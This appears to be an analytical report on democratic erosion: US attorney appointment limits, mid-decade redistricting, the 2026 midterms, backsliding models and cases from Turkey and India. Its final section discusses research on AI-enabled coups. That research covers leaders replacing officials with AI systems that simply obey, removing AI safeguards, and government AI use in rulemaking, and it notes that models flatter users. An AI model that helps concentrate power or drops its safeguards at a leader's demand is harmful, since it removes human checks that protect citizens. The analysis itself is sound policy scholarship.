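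Trump's party had a Senate majority, but by custom the Senate does not confirm a US attorney if the senators from the nominee's state object, and both of New Jersey's senators were Democrats. Alina Habba, Trump's former personal lawyer, became interim US attorney there in March 2025. As her 120-day interim term was running out in July, the district's federal judges chose her deputy to succeed her. The attorney general dismissed the deputy the same day and gave Habba the deputy's post, from which she became acting US attorney. A federal judge ruled in August that she was serving unlawfully. An appeals court agreed on 1 December, and she resigned a week later, having stayed in charge for about four months beyond the 120-day limit.

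The limit had its largest effect in Virginia, where the government faced a second deadline. Prosecutors had until 30 September 2025 to charge James Comey, a former FBI director and a critic of Trump, over testimony he gave to Congress in 2020. The US attorney, Erik Siebert, doubted the case and left under pressure on 19 September. Three days later the attorney general appointed Lindsey Halligan, a White House aide who had never been a prosecutor. She obtained an indictment on 25 September.

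In November a judge dismissed the case against Comey, along with one against Letitia James, New York's attorney general. She held that the 120-day limit applies to the vacancy as a whole, not to each person who fills it. The period had begun with Siebert's appointment in January and ended in May, so the U.S. attorney general no longer had the power to appoint Halligan. By the time of the ruling, the deadline for charging Comey had passed. The Justice Department appealed, and two grand juries refused to indict James again.

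By January 2026 judges had also found that Trump's choices for US attorney in Nevada, Los Angeles and northern New York were serving unlawfully, but the judge in the Los Angeles case let Bill Essayli keep running the office as its first assistant. In February judges in northern New York and Virginia named their own US attorneys, and the administration dismissed both within hours. The government lost some important cases and several of its preferred officials because of the limit, but judges did not gain control of the posts.

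### Redrawing districts between censuses

States redraw their districts for the House of Representatives after the national census every ten years. Federal law requires this but does not forbid redrawing them more often, so in most states the ten-year interval was largely a habit. In the summer of 2025, Trump asked Texas to redraw its map at once, hoping to win five more seats in 2026.

Democrats in the Texas House tried to use the legislative calendar to block a new congressional map. The House cannot act unless two-thirds of its members are present, and a special session lasts at most 30 days. More than 50 Democrats left the state on 3 August, hoping to stay away until the session expired. But the governor can call as many sessions as he likes, and he called a second one on the day the first ended. The Democrats came back after two weeks, and the map was law by the end of the month.

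In November a federal court blocked Texas's new congressional map as a probable racial gerrymander. In December the Supreme Court let Texas use it, partly because candidates were already campaigning for the March primary. A government that changes election rules shortly before a vote can benefit from judges' reluctance to change them again.

California's constitution gave the job of drawing congressional districts to an independent commission, so Democrats there needed voters' permission to respond. They held a referendum on a map that could gain them up to five seats, and on 4 November 2025 about 64 percent voted yes. The process took about two and a half months, nearly all of it spent waiting for election day. Missouri and North Carolina each redrew their maps to gain one more Republican seat. In Indiana, 21 Republican state senators joined the Democrats in December to reject a new map,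 despite pressure from Trump.

### The 2026 midterms

The midterm elections took place on 3 November 2026, the date set by federal law. Trump had tried to change how states run elections with a March 2025 order that demanded proof of citizenship and restricted voting by mail. Courts blocked many of its provisions. The Justice Department also sued 24 states that refused to hand over their voter lists. But neither the president nor any court could have extended the sitting House's term, because the Constitution ends it on 3 January 2027.

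Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms (Associated Press, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, 2026). According to Mesa's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026), they gained seven Senate seats, for a total of at least 54 of 100, and won an estimated 255 of 435 House seats. *Democrats have now flipped over 40 House seats* (CBS News, 2026) reports that some of the flipped districts were once considered safely Republican.

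Redistricting changed the odds in particular districts, but the swing against Republicans was too large for the new maps to save their House majority. ABC News' *Who won the redistricting war?* (2026) notes that Democrats held seats that Republicans had redrawn to win. One likely reason is that a party can create more winnable districts only by spreading its supporters more thinly, which makes its seats easier to lose if opinion turns against it.

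The result supports scholars who had judged American institutions to be resilient. The political scientist Kurt Weyland had argued before Trump's return that populist leaders rarely destroy democracy where institutions are strong and hard to change, as he judged them to be in the United States. Thomas Carothers, speaking mainly of other countries in the European Center for Populism Studies' *When Institutions Fail, Protest Becomes the Last Line of Democratic Defense*, says that guardrails have held in numerous cases. V-Dem's researchers had written that the midterms would be decisive and that most recoveries begin around the end of the first electoral cycle. Still, a lost election tests whether voters can remove a majority more than it tests whether Congress or the courts could have restrained the president in the 22 months before it.

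Staggered terms slow a party taking over the Senate, but they also limited how much voters could strengthen the opposition in one election. Only 35 Senate seats were up for election, and Democrats held 34 of the others. They would have had to win 33 of the 35 to reach the two-thirds needed to override a veto or remove the president after an impeachment.

### What a new majority can undo

From January the Senate can refuse to confirm Trump's nominees, and the House can investigate his administration and withhold money. Congress can also try to rebuild the agencies' independence by requiring a minimum number of members (a quorum) or votes from both parties for any decision, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. But this needs a statute, which Trump can veto until his term ends on 20 January 2029. Until then, refusing to confirm nominees is the stronger tool, because enough empty seats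 at a small commission can stop all decisions where the law sets a quorum, as they did at the labor board in 2025.

Executive orders are the easiest actions to reverse, since the next president can revoke them in a day, but their effects may last much longer. Nord and colleagues report that about 70 percent of the attorneys in the Justice Department's civil rights division left, and a new administration would need years to recruit and train replacements. The pardons are permanent, and the harm to people who lost aid will remain even if Congress funds the programs again.

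Trump's departure date looks secure. The Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and an amendment would now need the votes of many Democrats. Federal judges have life tenure, and the Federal Reserve's governors have so far kept their seats. Members of most other agencies have lost their protection from dismissal, whichever party appointed them, so the next president will be able to dismiss Trump's commissioners from the first day in office, as easily as Trump dismissed Slaughter.

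## Caution as a rival explanation of slowness

Most elected leaders who have weakened democracy moved much more slowly than Donald Trump did in 2025, and some left legal powers unused for years. They may have chosen to go slowly because a sudden move could have united voters, courts, rival parties and the security forces against them.

On 7 December 2022, President Pedro Castillo of Peru suddenly announced that he was dissolving Congress and would rule by decree. That same day, the army refused to support him, Congress removed him and police arrested him. He was already weak and acted hours before an impeachment vote, so his failure doesn't prove that abrupt moves always fail. Kais Saïed's self-coup in Tunisia had succeeded the year before.

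Smaller steps make it harder for opponents to agree on a response. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that defenders of democracy can recognize a violent takeover but often disagree about whether a legal-looking change is a threat. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2021) likewise finds that incremental abuses divide and disorient the opposition. If a government shortens the terms of a broadcasting council, one opposition party may want to negotiate, another to sue and a third to march, while many voters do not notice.

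### Three models of gradual erosion

Game theorists have tried to work out when eroding democracy slowly would be an advantage. Their models make different assumptions about what voters know and different predictions about pace.

*Democracy and its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski, 2023) models an incumbent, the citizens and a series of challengers. In each period the incumbent can take a step that tilts elections. Citizens see the step and the current challenger, then decide whether to keep supporting the incumbent. Each step can raise the chance that the incumbent stays in office after losing the citizens' support. Suppose three steps raise that chance from zero to 20, 50 and then 80 percent. Citizens who change their minds after the first step still have an 80 percent chance of removing the incumbent, but only a 20 percent chance if they wait until after the third.

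The citizens in this model value democracy only because it lets them replace a bad leader later. Democracy is safe only when their opinion of the incumbent is neither very high nor very low. If they like the incumbent much better than any likely challenger, they knowingly let the erosion continue. If they dislike the incumbent, they withdraw their support, and the incumbent tilts elections as the only way to stay in office.

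The incumbent in this model takes every opportunity to become harder to remove, so he is not cautious. Erosion is gradual because each step gives him only a limited advantage. The model does not specify how often opportunities arise, which could depend on fixed dates or on how fast officials can prepare the next step.

Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, assume instead that voters do not know what the leader wants. The leader may be an ideologue, who wants only to change policy, or a "closet autocrat", who also wants power for its own sake. The leader proposes a reform that expands the government's powers. Voters see the reform but not the motive, and then decide whether to keep the leader.

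Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, give a simplified version with explicit payoffs. Let r be the size of the reform, b the policy change that voters want and a the probability they assign to the leader being a closet autocrat, all between 0 and 1. Either kind of leader will use the new powers in full. Keeping the leader therefore costs voters (r − b)² for a policy they don't quite want, plus an expected ar² for abuse of power. Replacing the leader costs b², because policy then stays as it was. Voters keep the leader as long as

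r ≤ 2b / (1 + a)

If b is 0.4, voters accept a reform of up to 0.73 when they see a one-in-ten chance of a closet autocrat, but only up to 0.53 when they see an even chance.

In one equilibrium, both kinds of leader propose the largest reform that voters will accept, so voters cannot tell from it which kind they have. A closet autocrat would then hold back until re-elected and move faster afterwards. This gives a leader a reason to wait for an election even if the government already has all the seats it needs. Chiopris and colleagues report that a survey experiment in Poland supported the model's implications.

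In a third model, from Grillo and Prato's *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding* (2021), voters judge a leader against what they expected. The leader first decides whether to challenge a democratic norm and then how far to go. Voters do not know how extreme the leader is, so after a challenge they fear the worst. If the leader then partly retreats, voters' relief can outweigh their dislike of the damage.

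A voter with no stake in the policy gets a payoff of 0 if the leader respects the norm. After the leader challenges it, the voter expects −0.80. A partial retreat leaves damage worth −0.35, which is 0.45 better than expected. If relief counts as much as the damage itself, the voter's payoff is −0.35 + 0.45, or 0.10, so the voter ends up happier than if the leader had never challenged the norm. The model predicts that leaders will repeatedly advance and then partly retreat, making the alarming move first.

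Grillo and Prato illustrate this with the 2019 mayoral election in Istanbul, which the Turkish electoral council annulled after Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party narrowly lost. Turks opposed the ruling by a margin of 36 percentage points. The opposition won the rerun by a larger margin, and Erdoğan accepted the result. His net approval fell from −2.2 percent in March to −6.6 in April, then rose to +1.3 by September. These figures fit the argument only loosely. The fall came before the council annulled the vote in May, although his party was already contesting the result, and other events also affect approval over six months.

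### Do voters punish abrupt erosion more?

In *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, Yeung (2025) tested the effect of the order of steps on 4,234 American adults in January 2024. They read about a hypothetical governor who shared their party and policy views and took six actions, three months apart. After each action, they said whether they would vote to recall the governor. One group saw six violations of democratic norms in order of increasing severity, from barring outside donations for running elections to proposing to abolish the bipartisan election commission. A second group saw the same violations in reverse order, a third in mixed order, and a fourth saw six controversial but democratic actions instead.

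Respondents turned against the governor sooner when they saw the worst violation first. After one action, 52 percent of them would have removed the governor, compared with 30 percent of those who saw the mildest violation first. After two actions, the figures were 68 and 46 percent. Over the whole experiment, respondents who saw the worst violations first were 32 percent more likely to turn against the governor in any given period. By the sixth action the difference had disappeared. Only 18 to 19 percent of each group that saw violations had never voted for removal, compared with 40 percent of the group that saw none.

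A mild start therefore gained the governor time but almost no permanent support. A real leader might use that time to capture the election commission before voters turned. The result counts against starting with the most severe violation, but it does not fully test Grillo and Prato's model, because the governor never withdrew anything.

The experiment also did not test the effect of speed. The actions came three months apart in every group, so Yeung compared different orders at the same pace. A direct test would spread identical actions over one year for some respondents and six years for others, which is hard to simulate in a survey that takes minutes.

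*The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding* (Clayton 2022) tested whether people see a preparatory step as a threat to democracy. In a survey of 2,914 American adults, one group read that a state legislature had given itself the power to reject election results. Another group also read that the majority had then lost an election and used this power to reject the outcome. In the first group, 64.8 percent saw a threat to democracy, compared with 75.1 percent in the second. About 44 percent supported the law alone, and about a third supported the full sequence. A leader gains something by taking the preparatory step first, but most people who read only about that step already saw it as a threat.

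Voters may also see what is happening and support the government anyway. *Slouching towards Authoritarianism?* (Ahlquist, Ichino and colleagues, 2015) found that Hungarians were widely aware of Fidesz's changes to the electoral rules around the 2014 election, which Fidesz won. In a Polish experiment, *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power*, people thought reforms to checks and balances were well meant if their own party proposed them and malicious if another party did. *Democratic transgressions embedded in reality* (2026) points out that most research of this kind uses hypothetical acts by hypothetical politicians. Yeung acknowledges that voters may be attached to a real governor and less willing to remove one, so Yeung's experiment may exaggerate the punishment real leaders have to fear.

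The usual order of real declines fits the caution explanation reasonably well. Elections tend to weaken last, and Yeung's respondents considered interference with elections the most harmful of the six violations. But Sato and colleagues also found that declines typically ended in breakdown if the government limited the election authority's independence early. Perhaps only leaders with little to fear dare to start by limiting that independence.

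### Turkey, 2002 to 2017

Erdoğan's party came to power in November 2002 with 363 of 550 seats, and more than fourteen years passed before voters approved the executive presidency. In its first years the government abolished the death penalty, reduced the army's political role and opened membership talks with the European Union. These reforms may have been sincere, but a closet autocrat could also have had good reason to carry them out, because they weakened an army that had forced out an elected government as recently as 1997.

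The president's fixed term accounts for some of the delay. Parliament could send a constitutional amendment to a referendum with 330 votes, but the president could return it, and passing it again required 367. President Ahmet Necdet Sezer, a secularist who often opposed the government, held office until August 2007. His successor, Abdullah Gül, came from the governing party, which by then had 341 seats.

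From that point the party could have put changes to the courts to a referendum. Drafting was not the obstacle either, since a group of law professors had written a new constitution at the party's request in 2007, though it was fairly liberal and the party shelved it. The government had good reason to be careful, because in July 2008 six of the Constitutional Court's eleven judges voted to ban the party, one short of the number required.

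The government held a referendum on the courts in September 2010, three years after Gül took office. Fifty-eight percent of voters approved the changes, which enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 regular judges to 17, and the council that appoints and disciplines other judges from 7 members to 22. The government combined these changes with popular ones, such as stronger protection of personal data, and the European Commission welcomed the package as a step in the right direction.

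The wait for an executive presidency had more to do with a lack of votes. The party won 327 seats in 2011, three short of the number needed for a referendum, and 317 in November 2015. It got the amendment through parliament in January 2017 only with the help of a nationalist party, and 51 percent of voters approved it that April. *How Voters Respond to Presidential Assaults on Checks and Balances*, a study of Turkey, suggests that leaders also have reason to wait until they look unbeatable, because their own supporters may hesitate to create a powerful office that an opponent might win.

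The clearest evidence of caution comes from July 2016, when part of the army attempted a coup and failed. The next day, the judicial council suspended more than 2,700 judges and prosecutors. Nobody could have compiled such a list overnight, so officials had probably prepared much of it earlier. No term had ended and no election had taken place, but the coup attempt had given the government a justification and made resistance much less likely.

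### India since 2014

Narendra Modi's government could not pass every law it wanted through the upper house, but many of its moves against critics needed no new law. It canceled Greenpeace India's registration in 2015. In 2020 Amnesty International closed its Indian office after the authorities froze its bank accounts. Tax officials searched the BBC's offices in 2023, weeks after the broadcaster released a documentary critical of Modi. In March 2024, shortly before a general election, a federal agency arrested Arvind Kejriwal, the chief minister of Delhi and a leading opponent.

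The government says its agencies were enforcing the law. But it controlled the same agencies in 2014, and no fixed date explains why its targets became more prominent over ten years. The sequence resembles the one that Yeung's respondents were slowest to punish. It may also have been a series of reactions to particular critics, in which case it was gradual but unplanned.

India's government was slow to take a legal step that was open to it. In December 2019 parliament passed a law making it easier for non-Muslim migrants from three neighboring countries to become citizens. Large protests followed. The law could not operate until the government issued rules, which it was free to do from January 2020. Instead, the government repeatedly asked parliamentary committees for extensions and did not issue the rules until March 2024. The pandemic explains part of this four-year delay, but hardly all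 of it.

### Telling caution from dates

If a government leaves an available legal step unused, that suggests caution is slowing it down. If it has a step ready and takes it on the first permitted day, it was more likely waiting for the date. The table applies this test to six steps.

| Step | Earliest opportunity | Date taken | Likely cause of the timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New president of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal | 20 December 2016 | 21 December 2016 | Date |
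| Dismissal of El Salvador's constitutional judges | 1 May 2021 | 1 May 2021 | Date |
| Mexico's judicial amendment | 1 September 2024 | 15 September 2024 | Date |
| Turkey's court referendum | Late 2007 | September 2010 | Caution |
| India's citizenship rules | January 2020 | March 2024 | Caution and the pandemic |
| El Salvador's quicker amendment procedure | 1 May 2024 | 29 January 2025 | Unclear |

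The last case shows that leaving a step unused does not prove caution, because Nayib Bukele's party left one unused when it had little to fear. Better evidence would be a finished draft that the government shelved after protests, or a sudden acceleration once the danger had passed, as in Turkey in 2016.

Elections make the test harder to apply because a cautious leader also waits for them. It helps to check whether the election gave the government any new legal power. Mexico's coalition gained the seats it needed in June 2024, so it had been waiting for legislative votes. India's government ended the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir in August 2019, about ten weeks after its re-election. The election didn't change its legal power, since it had a lower-house majority before and after the vote and lacked an upper-house majority both times. A leader worried about voters would choose to act at that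 point, with the next general election almost five years away. But the victory may have persuaded regional parties to support the change, so caution is not the only possible explanation.

Most of the steps that governments took on the first permitted day were single appointments or votes by majorities that were ready to act. Caution seems to matter more for how long a whole program takes, because it affects which steps a leader attempts. Fidesz, for example, had the votes to dismiss every constitutional judge in 2010 but never tried.

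### Dates that make leaders cautious

Caution and fixed dates may not be fully separate causes. Clayton summarizes the political scientist Barry Weingast's argument that citizens can restrain a leader only if they agree on their basic rights and on when the leader has violated them. A fixed date helps them agree that a violation has occurred, because everyone can see that an election due in February has not taken place, while people can argue for months about whether a new media law is an attack on democracy.

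When Macky Sall postponed Senegal's election, protests began immediately and the Constitutional Council annulled the decision within two weeks. If leaders go slowly because they fear this kind of response, some of the delay that looks like caution is caused by the calendar. A leader who changes a date lawfully and well in advance may then both remove the wait and deprive opponents of an obvious moment to act.

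But a visible date does not make every leader cautious. Trump knew from his first day back in office when the midterm elections would be, and moved fast anyway. A clear violation also does not guarantee a united response. In Clayton's survey, a quarter of respondents saw no threat to democracy even when a legislature threw out an election it had lost.

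## The labor of erosion and what AI could shorten

A leader with no date to wait for and little to fear still needs people to write the laws, defend them in court, fill vacant posts, watch opponents, bring cases against them and run the government's publicity. If governments have been slow because they lacked such people, AI could make erosion much faster.

### Where governments have been short of labor

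Governments have rarely had to wait for a legal text to be drafted. Mexico's governing coalition had its judicial amendment ready months before it had the votes, and El Salvador's government left a finished draft constitutional reform unused for years. Tsveta Petrova suggests that Poland's government moved faster than Hungary's because it could copy Hungary's example. That is some evidence against this pattern, but Poland's government copied a method more than a set of documents.

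Legal argument has mattered less than which judges hear it. More hours of research would probably not have persuaded the Sri Lankan judges who ruled unanimously against President Sirisena, and the judges Nayib Bukele's party appointed needed little persuading.

Finding loyal people has been difficult. El Salvador's government had about two hundred posts to fill after it retired older judges, and the work of choosing judges may be one reason Venezuela's new Supreme Court seats stayed empty for months. People who are both willing and qualified can be scarce even in a large country. The Trump administration, for example, relied on an aide who had never been a prosecutor to charge James Comey.

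Surveillance used to need enormous staffs. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, or one for every 180 people. Elected governments that weaken democracy have watched far fewer people. Poland's prosecutor general reported in 2024 that the authorities had used the spyware Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022, including criminal suspects and the head of the main opposition's 2019 campaign. Somebody has to read and listen to what such spyware collects, so AI that does this work cheaply could help a government watch many more people.

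Staffing also limits selective enforcement. The US tax agency audits well under 1 percent of individual returns each year, though it has the power to examine any of them. A government already has enough auditors to harass a hundred critics, but not enough to investigate every donor to the opposition.

Propaganda needs writers, but finding them has been easier than gaining control of media outlets. In November 2018, owners friendly to Viktor Orbán handed more than 400 Hungarian media outlets to a single foundation. AI makes it cheaper to tailor messages to individual voters, but a lack of writers does not seem to have held back Orbán's party, Fidesz.

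Labor shortages have therefore seldom delayed the decisive early steps, which take a parliamentary majority and a few dozen capable people. They have done more to limit how many people a government can watch, prosecute or replace.

### The case that AI removes the limit

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar expect AI to change this. The paper, published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, mostly concerns coups but also covers leaders who remove checks on their power from within the political system. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion and public administration.

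Their first claim is that cheap AI labor would increase state capacity, meaning how much a government is able to do. Governments often leave legal powers partly unused because they lack the staff. With AI, a leader could use those powers fully, for instance by enforcing laws selectively against opponents and expanding surveillance. A modest version of this has already happened. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had ChatGPT screen humanities grants, according to Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. This lets a small team sort through files that it would otherwise have to hand to career officials.

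The second claim is that a leader could remove a check on their power by replacing those officials with AI systems that simply obey. Government employees can interpret an order narrowly, refuse it or tell the press. Forethought considers replacing them this way especially dangerous in bodies that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

The third claim is that a leader with exclusive access to very capable AI would have better political strategy. Such a leader could win elections by large margins, dismantle checks while keeping plausible deniability, and find legal loopholes. Large margins would matter most for fixed dates, because a party with enough seats can change most of those dates. But Davidson and his co-authors say it isn't clear how much better than people AI will be at campaigning and political strategy.

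One objection is that developers and the public will insist that government AI obey the law. Forethought agrees there will be pressure for this, but replies that heads of state also have legitimate authority, so it is hard to specify when a system should refuse them. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about what the law requires, and in an emergency a government may deploy AI with little scrutiny.

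A leader could also remove the safeguards. Davidson and his co-authors concede this but reply that a government cannot rewrite an AI supplier's terms of service on its own. They add that many leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, so even removable safeguards could prevent some attempts.

In the United States, the AI supplier Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands about what its Claude models should be able to do. The government then declared the company a supply chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing business with it. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that a federal judge found these measures "illegal and baseless". According to the technology blog Techdirt, the judge considered them unlawful retaliation for protected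 speech.

The supplier refused and stayed in business, but it needed an independent court to do so. The ruling also does not stop a government from buying from a more compliant company or running a freely available model.

### Federal rulemaking as a test

By late 2026, a government with access to the leading models can get a competent draft of most laws, orders or legal briefs within minutes, but checking the draft takes longer. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, compares language models to diligent junior staff. The models can explain legal concepts, argue both sides of a question and sort public comments, but they also make factual mistakes in confident prose and tend to tell users what they want to hear. Ascher concludes that agencies should use them no faster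 than staff can review their output. Stronger models have appeared since the essay came out in April, but officials are still legally responsible for what they sign.

American federal rulemaking helps show how much AI could speed up a government, because its records separate the time spent writing from the time spent waiting. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make or repeal a binding rule must usually publish a proposal, invite comments, answer the significant ones and publish a final rule. A White House office reviews important rules before each publication, and people harmed by a rule can sue. Most of these rules have nothing to do with democratic erosion, but a government that wanted to weaken its critics or its own civil service would often have to use the same procedure.

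#### DOGE's plan

A DOGE presentation that leaked in July 2025 described an AI tool for repealing regulations. *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the goal was to analyze more than 200,000 regulations and eliminate half of them by January 2026. According to the presentation, as quoted in *DOGE Unleashes AI to Dismantle 200K Regulations* in The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, the task would have taken people about 3.6 million hours. That is a year's work for about 1,800 full-time staff.

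DOGE said the tool would save 93 percent of the hours, leaving work for about 126 people. Ascher and Lewis add in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that DOGE allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each proposed repeal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. At that rate, someone could deal with 100,000 comments in about 17 minutes. Thubron reports in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* that the tool also made legal errors.

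Even if the tool had written every document instantly, the proposals would still have had to wait for review and comment. The table adds the longest reviews the White House allows to a 60-day comment period, which is a common length, though the Act sets no minimum.

| Wait | Ordinary rule | Repeal with fast review | Repeal as "unlawful", without comment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House review of the proposal | 120 days | 28 days | None |
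| Public comment | 60 days | 60 days | None |
| White House review of the final rule | 120 days | 28 days | 14 days |
| Total | 300 days | 116 days | 14 days |

On the ordinary schedule, a repeal that DOGE's tool drafted in July 2025 might not have been final until May 2026, well after the deadline. But the president controlled most of that wait. Dobkin and colleagues explain that a White House memorandum introduced shorter reviews for deregulation in October 2025. This change removed up to 184 days without a new law or any AI.

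#### Transportation's plan

The Department of Transportation went further and planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini, ProPublica reported in January 2026. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter told staff that the model could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing. The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting.

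If the department met that target, writing a repeal and completing the waiting periods would take about five months with fast review, plus the time needed to answer comments. Complex rules have often taken years, so AI could save a lot of time in rulemaking even if every waiting period stayed the same. The department also had fewer people to do or check the work. It had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since Trump's return.

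Faster drafting might make agencies less tempted to skip public comment. Aida argues in *Ticking the Boxes* that if AI lets agencies meet the Act's requirements easily, the case for loosening them weakens. But she also warns that the process could become a pretense. An agency could tell a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments" and publish thorough replies that no one at the agency had thought about. An employee given the same task might develop doubts while writing.

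#### How many rules came out sooner

Nobody appears to have counted the rules that agencies finished sooner because of AI. The only specific example ProPublica found was an aviation rule that the Transportation Department had drafted with AI but not yet published. A DOGE associate pitched an AI tool at the housing department, but the consumer group Public Citizen says it is unclear whether the department ever used it. DOGE has since disbanded. By August 2026, agencies were using or testing AI mainly to handle public comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

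The overall figures show no surge either. Ascher and Lewis noted in early 2026 that the expected wave of repeals had not arrived. *Behind the $211.8 Billion*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, reports that the administration's own list has 646 deregulatory actions, while DOGE had wanted to eliminate about 100,000 regulations. One action can repeal many regulations, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large. The government also claimed 129 deregulatory actions for every new regulation, but an analysis quoted by Government Executive (2026) found that officials had "gamed" the method by counting only significant new rules but a much broader range of deregulatory actions.

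Federal agencies issued 862 final rules in the first four months of 2026, according to *Deregulation by the numbers* (2026), an article from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors deregulation. At that pace, they would issue about 2,600 in a year, compared with 2,441 in 2025.

The government also publishes an agenda of the rules its agencies are working on. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2026) reports that active items rose from 2,099 in the spring 2025 edition to 2,518 in the 2026 edition, while completed items fell from 910 to 628. Agencies may be starting rules faster than they can finish them, but the fall in completed items could also reflect fewer withdrawals. Withdrawn rules count as completed, and new presidents withdraw many of their predecessors' proposals. The spring 2021 edition, the first under Joe Biden, listed 787 completed items.

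*Trump's Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Cary Coglianese as saying that the gap between promises and results resembles the one in Trump's first term, before agencies had these tools. The article appeared only months after the Transportation Department's demonstration, so the figures are too early to show what faster drafting will do, especially for rules that were in public comment at the time.

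#### Skipping public comment

The fastest repeals skipped public comment, and no one has reported that they depended on AI. In April 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to repeal a definition that limited water flow from showerheads. The department did so within a week, giving no reason except the president's order. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) suggests that nobody sued because nearly all showerheads already met the old standard.

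An agency may skip public comment if it has "good cause", meaning that the process would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Courts have traditionally treated this as a narrow exception for emergencies, but agencies used it often before 2025. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a study by Congress's audit office, found that agencies cited good cause for about 71 percent of the major interim final rules it reviewed, which take effect before the agency invites comments.

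Two such rules show how much time this can save. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency postponed pollution deadlines for steel plants and for oil and gas producers. It took comments afterwards and issued the final versions on 3 December. The postponement for steel plants therefore took effect five months sooner than the final rule, and the one for oil and gas producers four months sooner.

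Environmental groups challenged the steel rule by the end of July 2025, within a month of its publication. The court heard arguments in May 2026 and dismissed the challenge that July, because the final rule had replaced the interim one. The court said it could offer no meaningful relief even if the agency had lacked good cause. By then, the delay the industry wanted had been in effect for a year. Writing the challenge faster would have saved the groups a few weeks at most.

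Other attempts failed. In February 2026 the Justice Department issued an immigration appeals rule without first taking public comment. Under the rule, many people facing deportation would have lost their appeals by default. A federal court struck down the parts that did not qualify for an exception to the comment requirement, and the government appealed. In October 2026 the administration asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may strike down rules for everyone, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If judges could block a rule only for the people who sue, agencies would have more to gain from acting before taking comment.

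The White House made the most ambitious attempt to bypass public comment. Beginning in February 2025, it told agencies to identify rules that conflicted with ten recent Supreme Court decisions and to repeal them without comment, arguing that the repeal of an unlawful rule doesn't require it. Agencies had the legal theory, the president's backing and software that could write the documents, yet Hart-Curran and Kranz found that few had repealed rules this way by August 2026.

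Legal risk is a plausible reason that agencies held back. Even a supporter of deregulation, writing in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *OIRA Urges Agencies to Invoke APA Good-Cause Exception for Unlawful Rules*, called a blanket claim of good cause "too thin a reed" for such a large project. If legal risk was the reason, better drafting would not have helped much, because agencies were worried about how judges would rule.

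### Does the calendar still limit what AI can do?

AI cannot make a judge's term end sooner or bring an election forward, so under the bottleneck formula it can save at most the time spent on labor. If labor accounts for a fifth of a ten-year erosion, eight years remain even if AI eliminates all of the labor time.

But a government can do more in those eight years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue more broadly that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while human deliberation and institutions would speed up much less. If technology advanced ten times faster, a four-year term would contain forty years of change at the old pace. A government could acquire new means of surveillance or persuasion, use them throughout its term and face voters before parliament had passed any law to restrict them.

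This is a serious problem for the view that fixed dates protect democracy, because the election would be held on time but the country would have changed greatly by then. How much it matters depends on what the government does in the meantime. Trump's many executive orders in 2025 did not keep his party from losing Congress in 2026. If elections remain fair, a large volume of government action is not enough by itself to keep a majority. A government that used the same four years to capture the election authority, or to build a file on every opposition donor, could make the next vote much less useful for protecting democracy.

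AI might also help a government find a bypass. A model could compare every clause of a constitution with every past ruling and look for provisions that a simple majority can change. Small governments with few constitutional lawyers would probably gain most. But in the cases so far, governments do not seem to have lacked ideas. India's government passed contested laws as money bills, and the Trump administration kept Alina Habba in charge of federal prosecutions in New Jersey by making her the deputy. A handful of lawyers can think of such workarounds in days, but the government still needs a speaker who will certify the bill or a court that will accept the appointment.

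A bypass therefore usually depends more on votes and compliant veto players than on labor. Hungary's 2016 amendment on migrants failed because it was two votes short, and more drafting could not have supplied them. This argument is weaker if AI helps a party win those votes. A government that won two-thirds of the seats through better campaigning could change the calendar openly, as Fidesz and Tisza both did.

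#### Officials who refuse

Fixed dates have also depended on people willing to enforce them. After losing the 2020 election, Trump asked Georgia's chief election official, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" 11,780 votes, and Raffensperger refused. Vice President Mike Pence refused to set aside electoral votes when Congress met to count them, and Trump's term ended on schedule two weeks later.

If obedient software did the work of government, fewer people would be in a position to refuse. But AI could not simply have taken over from Raffensperger or Pence, because the law gave their decisions to particular officeholders. A model can write an indictment in seconds, but a grand jury still has to approve it, and two grand juries refused to re-indict Letitia James. A government that wanted to automate such decisions would first have to change the law or persuade a court to allow it.

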